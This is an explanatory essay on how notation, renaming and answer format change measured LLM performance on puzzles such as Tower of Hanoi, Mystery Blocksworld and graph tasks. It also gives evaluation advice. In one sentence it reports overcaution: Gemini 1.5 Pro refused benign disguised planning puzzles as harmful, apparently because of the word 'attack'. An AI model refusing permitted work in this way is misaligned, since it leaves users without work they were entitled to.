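In binary, a target T with b digits can be close to 2^b, so the method's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the target. Going from 10 digits to 20, for example, can multiply the work by about a thousand. Subset sum is NP-hard when its numbers are written in binary. Unary notation represents a number by that many marks, so neither n nor T can exceed L, the total number of marks in the input. The method therefore takes at most about L² steps, which is polynomial in the input length.

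The method does the same additions in either notation, but unary makes the input so long that the work is small relative to its length. A tester who plots accuracy against prompt length could therefore make the same task seem to get harder slowly or steeply by changing the notation. Some problems stay hard even in unary. For example, bin packing, which asks how to fit objects into as few bins as possible, is still NP-hard.

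Switching between everyday notations matters much less. A number is only about 3.3 times as long in binary as in decimal, and new names for disks or blocks also change the length by a roughly constant factor. Constant factors in length don't change a puzzle's complexity class, so in theory a puzzle and its renamed versions are equally hard.

### Monsters and globes

People find some versions of the same problem harder than others. In 1974, the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon began publishing experiments on disguised versions of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, in which monsters hold globes of different sizes. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of two versions, which match the original as follows.

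| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Move a disk to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a monster's globe |
| Only the top disk of a stack may move | A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change |
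| No disk may go on a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | No globe may change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

The monster versions reverse the order of sizes, so the largest globe or monster corresponds to the smallest disk. Otherwise, the three puzzles have the same 27 positions and the same moves between them.

Hayes and Simon found that people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) give Hayes and Simon's 1977 averages as under two minutes for the original puzzle, with disks and pegs, and about 29 minutes for Monster Change. Hayes and Simon's 1985 paper with Kenneth Kotovsky, "Why Are Some Problems Hard?", tested a wider range of isomorphs. The hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was again the version with disks and pegs.

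The number of moves and the size of the search are the same in every version, so neither can explain these gaps. The 1985 paper's explanation is memory load. To check a move in Monster Move, a player compares the sizes of two globes. If one monster holds both, the player can compare them in one place, but if two monsters hold them, the player has to keep one size in mind. In Monster Change, the player also has to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. The team tested this by showing people single moves and asking whether they were legal. People answered more slowly when they had more to keep in mind.

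Slower checks alone couldn't explain such large differences in solution time. For most of the session, players moved slowly, broke rules and ended up no closer to the goal than when they started. Then they finished in a quick run with few mistakes, which looked much the same in every version. The pauses in that final run suggest that they were planning moves in pairs. Kotovsky and his colleagues concluded that the effort of remembering and applying the rules had kept people from planning even two moves ahead, and that they made progress once practice had reduced this effort. So the wording mostly affected how long people took to learn the rules.

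Kotovsky and Kushmerick turned this account into a computer simulation that could hold about five items in memory. Its choice of moves correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, against 0.44 for a program that moved at random. But the researchers built part of the difference between the versions into the simulation as an assumption. When it broke a rule, it had a 60 percent chance of learning that rule in Monster Move but only 30 percent in Monster Change.

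Apple's simulator, which fails a solution at the first illegal move, would have failed most of the people in their experiments on puzzles with a five-move solution. People averaged 8.5 illegal moves in Monster Move and 12 in Monster Change. The experimenters made them take back each illegal move and showed them the broken rule again. People averaged 15.5 legal moves in both versions, so counting only legal moves would have hidden the effect of the wording.

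Lewis and Spoor doubt that memory is the real obstacle in Monster Change. They argue that people struggle to imagine objects changing size, and that clicking on a computer display lets them try a change without having to imagine it. People who solved the problem by clicking took an average of 23 minutes when an invalid solution sent them back to the start, while six people who worked on paper took 42. A display also helps memory, so this result fits either explanation. Their better evidence comes from the 1985 study, in which some people used physical monsters with inflatable balloons. These people could see all the sizes at all times, yet they took 19 minutes, against 14 for those without balloons. The dispute remains open because the paper group was very small and the balloons had valves that were awkward to operate.

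Physical objects can also enforce rules. *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) points out that when disks sit on real pegs, nobody has to remember to take only the top one, because the pegs prevent anything else. Someone with only a written description has to remember that rule and check it on every move. A language model working from a text prompt always has to do the same, even when the text is about disks and pegs.

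### Blocks World with the words replaced

The best-known isomorph for language models comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group. Its Blocks World prompt explains in plain English that the player can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, one at a time. Picking up a block and putting it somewhere count as two actions, whereas Apple's version counts them as one move. The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces "pick up" with "attack" and says that one block "craves" another instead of sitting on it. The solutions and their lengths stay the same.

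Early models solved almost none of the disguised puzzles. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. The best model without reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent in ordinary words and 0.8 percent in disguise. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8 percent in ordinary words and 52.8 percent in disguise. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the disguised puzzles on the grounds that they were harmful, presumably because of words like "attack".

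When Valmeekam and colleagues used random strings as names, o1-preview's score fell further, to 37.3 percent. They also switched the prompt from English to PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so either change could have caused the extra drop. In their earlier tests, models without reasoning had done worse in PDDL. Part of the drop came from o1-preview wrongly declaring puzzles impossible, which it did for 11.5 percent of the solvable random-string puzzles and none of the ordinary ones.

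Newer models lose much less performance when the names in a problem are meaningless. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight planning domains, including Blocks World with up to 477 blocks. They kept the problems in PDDL but replaced every name with a random string.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
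|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won part of a 2023 competition. It doesn't use the meanings of names, so its unchanged score confirms that the problems themselves didn't get harder. The figures for single domains are less reliable because each domain has only 45 problems. Gemini 3 Pro even solved more Blocks World problems with random strings than with ordinary names (39 versus 35).

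On PlanBench's own, much smaller problems, the disguise makes little difference for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working unaided, solved about 97 percent of problems across four sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, with little variation between sets.

 GPT-5.4 did much worse without help, so this isn't yet true of every recent model.

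Models can sometimes recognise the puzzle despite the random strings, too. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocks World, from their structure, and never recognised the other four. With random strings, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its score depended on recalling familiar domains, it should have lost more in the four it didn't recognise.

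The choice of new names can affect accuracy more than the decision to rename. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block puzzles rewritten with 15 different sets of names. The model solved 96 percent of the puzzles in ordinary words, but only 5 to 47 percent in disguise, depending on the names. It did worst with words that already have their own relationships, such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest". When the names were random strings, as in one of the 15 sets, the model recognised the puzzle as Blocks World and wrote only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. A tester who used only one of these disguises could report a drop of anywhere from 49 to 91 percentage points, so it is better to use several and give the range.

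### Graphs in different words

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. The same graph can be written as a list of number pairs, sentences about who is friends with whom, or code. In *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) wrote random graphs in nine such ways and tested PaLM 62B, a long-outdated Google model. When they asked which nodes were connected to a given node, PaLM got 19.8 percent right if the prompt listed the edges one by one and 53.8 percent if the prompt grouped them by node.

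Both prompts contain the same information, but in the grouped version the tester has already put the answer on one line, so the model only has to copy it. In the other version, the model has to look through every edge.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. With the same graph description, a smaller model, PaLM 2 XXS, scored 42.8 percent when asked whether an edge joined two nodes and 60.8 percent when asked whether two people were friends. But the correct answer to 54 percent of these questions was "no", so always answering "no" would have beaten the first score and come close to the second. The question about friends may have changed how often the model answered "no" without helping it read the graph.

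Several of the nine descriptions change both the names of the nodes and the way edges are stated. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) notes that this makes the two effects impossible to separate, and that its own design has the same problem. Other studies have varied one thing at a time. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) kept a plain list of edges and changed only the syntax, for example from JSON, a common data format, to the conventions of a programming library. Accuracy varied by 3 to 5 percent for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, by about 6 percent for two small Qwen models, and by about 10 percent for models with extra training on graph problems. The larger variation in the last group suggests that their extra training was partly training in one format. *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (2026) compared lists of edges with lists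 grouped by node, and the grouped lists generally produced smaller errors, though not for every model and prompt.

### Digits and tokens

A model receives numbers as tokens, which the tester doesn't see. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a separate token for every number of up to three digits, so longer numbers were split. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compared splitting them from the left with splitting them from the right. The difference is clearest when a sum has more digits than the numbers added.

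| | Split from the left | Split from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 876 543 2 | 8 765 432 |
| Second number | 432 198 7 | 4 321 987 |
| Sum | 130 874 19 | 13 087 419 |

With a split from the right, each piece of the answer depends on the two pieces above it and a carry. For example, 432 + 987 is 1,419, which gives 419 and a carry of 1. With a split from the left, the pieces don't line up, so the middle piece of the answer, 874, depends on digits from two pieces of each number. Both models did better with the split from the right, and Singh and Strouse traced the advantage to the way the pieces line up. The gap was smaller in larger models. A tester can still cause the effect by accident, since adding commas or spaces to long numbers may change how they split.

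The order of the digits also affects how hard addition is for a model. People add from right to left because carries move that way, but a model normally writes its answer from left to right, and the first digit can depend on the last ones. For example, 4,996 + 5,003 is 9,999, while 4,996 + 5,004 is 10,000. A model without a reasoning trace therefore has to work out how far the carries go before it writes anything. If the prompt asks for the last digit first, each new digit depends only on one column and a carry.

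Tests with random numbers rarely expose this. A carry passes straight through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten. The chance of six such columns in a row is one in a million, so a tester who wants long carries has to construct them.

### A shifted curve or faster growth

A new representation can lower accuracy by making every step a little more error-prone, in the same proportion at all puzzle sizes, which shifts the accuracy curve towards smaller puzzles. It can also add work that grows with puzzle size, so the gap between the two versions keeps widening.

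Suppose renaming the disks in the Tower of Hanoi raises a model's per-step error rate from 0.001 to 0.004. Under the p^T rule, the longest solution the model has at least a 50% chance of completing correctly falls from about 693 moves to about 173.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success, error rate 0.001 | Chance of success, error rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 60% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 36% |
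| 9 | 511 | 60% | 13% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 2% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 0.03% |

Quadrupling the error rate lowers the number of disks a model can handle at a given success rate by two, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. The second column of percentages is therefore the first moved up by two rows. On Checker Jumping, where the number of moves grows only quadratically, the same change would cut the size at which a model has an even chance of success from about 25 checkers of each colour to about 12. The same loss of accuracy per step therefore looks minor on Tower of Hanoi and drastic on Checker Jumping.

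The effect of changing how the problem is written can also look drastic if the tester tries only one puzzle size. At 10 disks, the model goes from solving the puzzle about a third of the time to almost never, although it applies the same procedure in both versions.

Growth is faster in the earlier question about connected nodes when the graphs contain half of all possible edges. Suppose the model misreads one item in 200, whether the item is an edge in a long list or a name on a single line.

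| Nodes | Edges to look through | Chance of no misreading | Names on one line | Chance of no misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 91% | 4 | 98% |
| 17 | 68 | 71% | 8 | 96% |
| 33 | 264 | 27% | 16 | 92% |

Doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the length of the line but quadruples the list of edges. With 9 nodes, a tester would hardly notice the difference between the two versions. With 33, the two versions would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model can read graphs.

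A tester needs scores at several sizes in both versions to tell whether the new version shifts the difficulty or makes it grow faster with size. If accuracy follows p^T, dividing the logarithm of the new version's accuracy by the logarithm of the old version's gives the approximate ratio of their per-step error rates, whatever the number of steps. In the Hanoi table, this ratio is about 4 at every size. A ratio that rises with size means the new version adds work as the puzzle grows.

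The same calculation for o1-preview's scores of 97.8 and 52.8 percent suggests that renaming made errors about 29 times as common, if independent slips explain the failures at all. These scores combine plans of 2 to 16 steps, so they don't show whether the ratio changed with plan length.

### Two explanations for a drop

A model may do worse on an isomorph because it relied on the problem's familiar wording. It may have learned how sentences about picking up blocks usually continue, but not a procedure that works for any four actions with the same rules. Alternatively, it may have a general procedure, but the new version takes more work because the model has to keep track of what "attack" means here while it plans.

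Showing that the wording caused a drop in performance doesn't explain why it did. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the names in 40 Blocks World instances with meaningless strings. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without built-in reasoning, solved 27 of the 40 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. It never refused, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions. Nothing else changed, so the names are the likely cause, although 40 instances give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. However, the model could write at most 2,048 tokens. QwQ-32B used about 3,600 on ordinary Blocks World and 16,000 on a disguised version, so the limit would have left little room for any extra reasoning the new names required.

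Supplying a translation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that it should help. It restores the familiar words and saves the model the work of figuring out the new ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the translation, its score rose only to 10 percent, compared with about 35 percent on the ordinary puzzles. They take this as a sign that the model couldn't combine translating with planning. That seems right, but the result doesn't show whether the model could have planned from a translated problem in a fresh prompt.

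Other controls separate the explanations better:

| Control | If the model relied on familiar wording | If the new version takes more work |
|---|---|---|
| Allow many more reasoning tokens | The gap stays about the same | The gap shrinks |
| Try several disguises of equal length | Scores depend on what the new words normally mean | Scores are similar |
| Keep the familiar words but change a rule | The model follows the old rule | The model follows the new rule |
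| Ask whether single moves are legal | Mistakes match the usual meaning of the words | Answers are mostly right but take more reasoning |

QwQ-32B's accuracy depended heavily on which words replaced the originals, even though every version had the same number of rules to learn, so the words' usual meanings were interfering. But the model also gradually adapted to the new meanings. Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked the internal activity linked to each action and found that, over the first 7,000 tokens or so, the activity for "attack", which stood for "pick up", became more like the activity for other words that replaced "pick up". At about that point, the model typically moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them, much as the people with the monster puzzles had to learn the rules before they could plan. When the researchers copied this later activity into the early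 part of new attempts, accuracy rose from about 33 percent to as much as 43 percent, so part of the original drop came from the effort of learning what the words meant.

Extra work seems to explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop on the disguised problems. It lost only 6 percent of the problems it had solved, and it used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised versions, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Some of the remaining gap may come from running out of tokens, which a higher limit would test.

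A tester could apply the same controls to the Tower of Hanoi by posing it with 3 to 10 disks, in ordinary words and in several disguises, under both a tight and a generous output limit. If the disguised versions fail two disks earlier than the ordinary one under the tight limit but match it under the generous one, the disguise mainly added work for the model. To change the rule, the tester could allow moves only between neighbouring pegs and check whether the model still writes out the standard 255 moves for 8 disks.

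## Choosing what answer to ask for

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks has 32,767 moves. In Apple's format, a move looks like [1, 0, 2] and takes about 10 tokens, so the full list would take about 330,000 tokens. The Claude and DeepSeek models in the Apple study could write 64,000. A program that prints the same list takes seven lines:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
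  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The third, fourth and fifth lines carry out the three stages of the standard procedure. Replacing the 15 with 20 makes the program print more than a million moves, though the program stays the same length.

A tester can ask for the list or the program, and there are two other common choices.

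| Answer | What the model writes for 15 disks | What does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 32,767 moves in one answer | Nothing |
| Next few moves from a given position | 10 moves, say, in each of 3,277 answers | Ordinary software passes the position from one prompt to the next |
| Program | A few lines | A computer runs the program |
| Solution found with tools | A program, and corrections after seeing what it does | A computer runs each version |

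To solve the puzzle, a model must recall or find a procedure, and then the model or a computer must execute it. How much of this work the model does depends on which of the four answers it is asked for.

### Whether the full list fits

In a June 2025 comment on the Apple study, Lawsen argued that models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi because of limits on output. The first version of the comment based this on a misreading. Apple's prompt told models to include the complete list of moves for any solution they explored while reasoning, and Lawsen took this to mean that a model had to write the list out again at every step. At 10 tokens per move, a solution with M moves would then take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens. That is 20,160 tokens for 6 disks and 81,280 for 7, which is over the limit. The models Apple tested began to fail at 7 and 8 disks, so the explanation seemed to fit closely.

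Lawsen corrected the comment after readers pointed out that models don't rewrite the list of moves at every step. The corrected version counts 10 tokens per move. Apple's results also rule out the first version, because R1 sometimes solved 8 disks, which would have taken 326,400 tokens by that version's estimate.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
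| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The token limit also has to cover the reasoning. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out that the models Apple tested spent 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on reasoning about moderately hard puzzles. Spending 20,000 tokens on reasoning still leaves 44,000 for the answer, which is enough for 12 disks.

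If the model instead works through every move in its reasoning and records where the disks are, at 50 tokens a move, before writing the final list, it needs 60 tokens per move in total. That comes to 15,300 tokens for 8 disks and 61,380 for 10, and the model exceeds its token limit at 11. So the limit could plausibly matter from 11 disks upwards, but not at 8. Khan and colleagues put the ceiling at about 13 disks and say this corresponds to the failures Apple reported, but those failures began five or six disks earlier.

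Shojaee and colleagues make the same point in their reply to critics, and the arithmetic supports them at 7 to 10 disks. The critics were right about the largest sizes, where no model could have scored above zero, and the revised study leaves out everything above 12 disks. Raising the token limit tenfold would make room for only about three more disks.

### Lists that stop early

In the corrected comment, Lawsen accepts that the models collapsed well before the limit and argues that they cut their answers short. A Twitter user who repeated the Hanoi test had found a model writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here", an answer that would score zero in Apple's simulator.

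Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error typically comes early in the list of moves. A list can fail because it contains an illegal move or because it stops before the puzzle is solved. In the failures that Igbinedion and colleagues classified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had usually stopped without completing a solution. Shojaee and colleagues recorded which kind of failure ended each solution, but their plots show only the move number at which it ended, so readers can't tell how many lists contained an illegal move and how many just stopped.

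Lawsen takes the early stops as a sign that the models understood the pattern, but a model could write "the pattern continues" without being able to produce the next move. A tester can check by giving the model its unfinished list and asking it to continue. It also helps to state in the prompt that every move must appear, and to report separate counts of answers with an illegal move, answers that stop early with every move correct, and answers that the output limit cut off.

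### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked four models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy", with answers of under 5,000 tokens. He gives no accuracy figures and says in a footnote that his budget didn't allow enough trials for a statistical sample.

Only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also in the Apple study. The test also doesn't compare the two kinds of answer on a puzzle where both were possible, since no model could have listed the moves for 15 disks. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both a list and a program at 8 disks would have made that comparison.

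The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen called the comment a joke filled with errors. In a post that Kellogg (2025) quotes, Lawsen says he had intended it as "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good. The comment still contains correct points, including that River Crossing is impossible with six pairs and a boat for three. Its origin as a joke is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

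The joke does matter for the Lua test, because Lawsen's own report is the only evidence for the result. Pushkin and Abbé nevertheless cite the comment in *LEAD* as evidence that the models could still plan, and say that "the very same models" from the Apple study had written the program in Python. The result is probably right, since the standard program is short and widely published, but that also makes the test weak, because a model may be repeating a program it has seen.

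Changing the task makes recall less useful. The tester can add the rule that disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, or ask for a program that works from any legal starting position. The seven-line program above assumes that the whole stack starts on the first peg, so it would print illegal moves if disk 3 started somewhere else. A program that handles every position has to check each disk, starting from the largest, and skip those already in place. The tester should run it from many positions and check its output with the same simulator used for a handwritten list, because a program with two pegs swapped can look correct on the page.

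### Letting the model use tools

A model with tools can run its program, see what goes wrong and try again. Khan and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested lacked such tools rather than the ability to reason, and they call the difference an "agentic gap". Their experiments used River Crossing, so they provide no direct evidence about the Tower of Hanoi.

Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to get five pairs across the river in a boat that holds three, and in some runs it wrongly answered that the puzzle was "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, o4-mini and GPT-4o, a model without built-in reasoning, solved the puzzles with two to five pairs. They usually wrote a breadth-first search, a program that tries every sequence of one crossing, then every sequence of two, and so on until one works.

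With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are too many positions for that. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan, ran it and submitted an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model simulated it, found the failure and switched to a method of ferrying pairs that worked.

This is a case study of two models, with no success rates, so it can't show how often either behaviour occurs. It does show how much the format changes the test. In the smaller puzzles, the search program found the solution, and the model had to translate the rules into code. With 20 pairs, the model also had to notice that its plan didn't work. A tester who uses this format should keep the log of every program the model ran, since the final answer looks the same whether the model got it right on its first attempt or its sixth.

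Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without tools when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. That is a fair point for someone deciding whether to use a system. Shojaee and colleagues, however, were testing the model's own reasoning, and a model with tools could run a search program instead of reasoning. They therefore had a reason to leave tools out, though the Chinese room argument they gave was poor.

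### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether answer length was the only obstacle by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for just a few moves at a time. They used Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 10 disks and ran ten trials at each size. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, and the team concluded that the difficulty lay in the puzzle's structure.

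That claim is too strong, because splitting the solution across prompts shortened only the individual answers. A run with 8 disks still needed 255 correct moves, and a model that gets 1 percent of moves wrong would finish it 8 percent of the time, however many prompts it was split across. Scoring each prompt separately, always starting from a correct position, would have shown whether single moves get harder as disks are added.

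The prompts also required the model to work out where it was in the solution from the position alone. For example, if a three-disk puzzle has disk 3 already on the goal peg and disks 1 and 2 on the middle peg, disk 2 has to go to the goal peg next, so disk 1 must first move out of the way to the first peg. With 8 disks, this reasoning can take eight steps, and the model has to repeat it in every prompt. A model writing one long list can continue from its last move.

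The team also tried having two copies of the model take turns and share a memory of the moves. This did worse, and problems began at 4 disks. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. Any legal Hanoi move can be undone, so a tester using this format needs to cap the number of moves and check whether the position is getting closer to the goal.

### A million moves

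In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and asked for one move per prompt.

Each prompt contained the position, the previous move and a rule. If the previous move was not of disk 1, the model must move disk 1 to the next peg, going from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise, it must make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The rule works for any even number of disks. The model also doesn't need the chain of checks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had to go through, because the previous move determines which half of the rule applies.

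For every move, the system collected at least three answers and went on until one answer led all the others by three votes. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A margin of one vote is the same as taking the first answer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the margin makes an enormous difference:

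| Margin (k) | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

This works only if mistakes are mostly independent. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that the model got wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about 0.1 percent to about 10 percent in answers longer than about 700 tokens.

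One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The paper prints two wrong answers for it. In both, the model treated the bottom disk of a stack as the top one and so moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was buried under ten smaller disks. The answers made the same illegal move but gave different positions afterwards, so the system counted them as different answers, which split the votes for that move.

The run shows that a small model can apply a simple rule about as reliably with 20 disks as with fewer, since the error rate per move hardly changed as the team added disks. It does not solve Apple's test, because the researchers chose the rule, and ordinary software stored the position, counted the votes and rejected malformed answers. The model never had to keep track of anything for longer than one move. Meyerson and colleagues say explicitly that they were testing execution. They also mention that models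 asked for a strategy most often suggest this one, which is some evidence that the models know it.

### Asking for the new position as well

Meyerson's prompts asked for the position after each move because the next prompt needed it. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé separated mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in writing down the resulting position. Most of o4-mini's errors on the Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves, while most of its errors on Checker Jumping came from copying the board incorrectly after choosing the right move, typically by losing one checker from a long row of identical letters.

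They also tested choosing the move and writing the new board separately, with 32 votes per move. The model did about as well on the whole task as it did when the prompt gave it the move and asked only for the new board, so writing the board limited its performance. Software could have updated the board without mistakes. A tester who asked only for the move would probably have reported a higher threshold for the same model and puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, as the disks already are, but they didn't test this.

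Voting can't fix an error that the model makes nearly every time. With 12 checkers of each colour, it raised o4-mini's success rate only from 0 to 16 percent. When the answers for a single move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé's system asked for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and took a vote on the move in question. This raised success to 56 percent, and GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent of the puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. A single move is therefore not always the easiest answer to get right, because the model sometimes gets a hard move right when it starts from a few moves earlier.

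Positions are useful even when the model doesn't need them, because they show the tester where a solution went wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an example of a model sorting five numbers by swapping neighbours. Starting from 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, it swaps the second and third numbers, which should give 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. It writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead, and every later step builds on the wrong list. The swap was legal, but the model wrote down the wrong result, which a list of swaps alone wouldn't have shown. According to the same paper, errors of this kind dominate in short problems, while loops become more common in long ones.

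### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues tried to isolate execution differently, by keeping the full list as the answer and adding the algorithm to the prompt. The models' accuracy collapsed at about the same problem sizes as before.

Giving the models the algorithm may not have helped on the Tower of Hanoi because they already knew it. "The Illusion of Thinking" addresses this objection with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle where an algorithm should help more, and finds that it didn't help there either. But the algorithm for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search, which still left the models to find the right moves by trial and error, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

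The pseudocode scans the board from left to right, tries to slide or jump each checker forward, and repeats this from the new position after each legal move. When it gets stuck, it goes back and tries the next option. With two checkers of each colour, the solution takes 8 moves. A solver that follows the pseudocode exactly makes 14, 6 of which lead to dead ends and have to be undone. The first dead end comes on the second move, when the other red checker slides forward and leaves no legal move. Larger boards have many more dead ends. The pseudocode was therefore mostly an instruction to search, which the models could have come up with without help.

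A direct procedure does exist. Red and blue take turns, starting with red. The number of moves per turn rises by one from 1 to N, stays at N for two more turns, then falls by one each turn back to 1. With two checkers of each colour, that is one red move, two blue, two red, two blue and one red. Each colour has at most one legal move at any moment, so there is nothing else to decide. If the models had failed with this procedure in the prompt, that would have been good evidence that they struggle with execution. *LEAD* uses a more complicated direct strategy, in which the model makes any legal move that doesn't create one of three losing patterns.

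The Hanoi half of the experiment is better, but Apple's pseudocode is still awkward to follow by hand. It is recursive, so with 8 disks a model has to remember up to eight unfinished calls, each with its own source and target peg. Meyerson's rule requires only the last move and the current position. The models Apple tested might have stayed accurate for longer with that rule. In the 10-disk test in *A model of errors in transformers*, the prompt included a simple algorithm, but accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew. So an easier procedure doesn't remove the problem, though nobody has compared the two procedures on the same model.

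### What each answer can show

| Answer | Finding a procedure | Knowing it | Executing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | Success suggests it, if the model can't have memorised the list | Failure doesn't show that the model lacks it | Tests it directly, for as long as the list fits |
| Full list, algorithm supplied | No test, unless the algorithm is itself a search | No test | Tests it directly, if every step says what to do next |
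| Next few moves, no rule supplied | Tests it, from positions in the middle of a solution | Tests whether the model can apply it from any position | Tests short stretches |
| Next move, rule supplied | No test | No test | Tests single steps, but not keeping track over a long answer |
| Program | Tests it only if the usual program won't work | Tests it directly | No test, because the computer does it |
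| Solution with tools | A search program may do it for the model | Tests whether the model can write down the rules and spot a failure | No test |

A tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by asking the same model for several of these answers to the same instance. Suppose a model fails to list the 255 moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, but can write a program that works from any legal position. It can then produce a general procedure, and probably isn't reciting a memorized one. Suppose also that, given the rule and one position at a time, it gets 999 moves in 1,000 right. At that rate it should complete the whole list about 77 percent of the time. If it almost never does, the failure comes from writing all the moves in a single answer, and the tester can look for the point where the model starts getting the disks' positions wrong or stops listing moves.

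## Reading a fall in accuracy

A model that makes the right Tower of Hanoi move 999 times in 1,000 solves the puzzle 88 percent of the time with 7 disks and 2 percent of the time with 12. On a chart of accuracy against the number of disks, that looks like a collapse, even though the model is as reliable at move 4,000 as at move 1.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. Squaring barely changes a number close to 1, so going from 5 disks to 6 lowers the success rate only from 97 to 94 percent. At 10 disks the rate is 36 percent, and it falls to 13 percent at 11 disks and 2 percent at 12.

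Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of moves, T, avoids this illusion. If the model gets each move right with a constant probability p, the logarithm of accuracy is T × ln(p), so the plot is a straight line. If the line bends downwards, the error rate per move is higher in longer solutions. Zero has no logarithm, so the tester needs several solution lengths at which the model sometimes succeeds.

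### How much 25 runs can show

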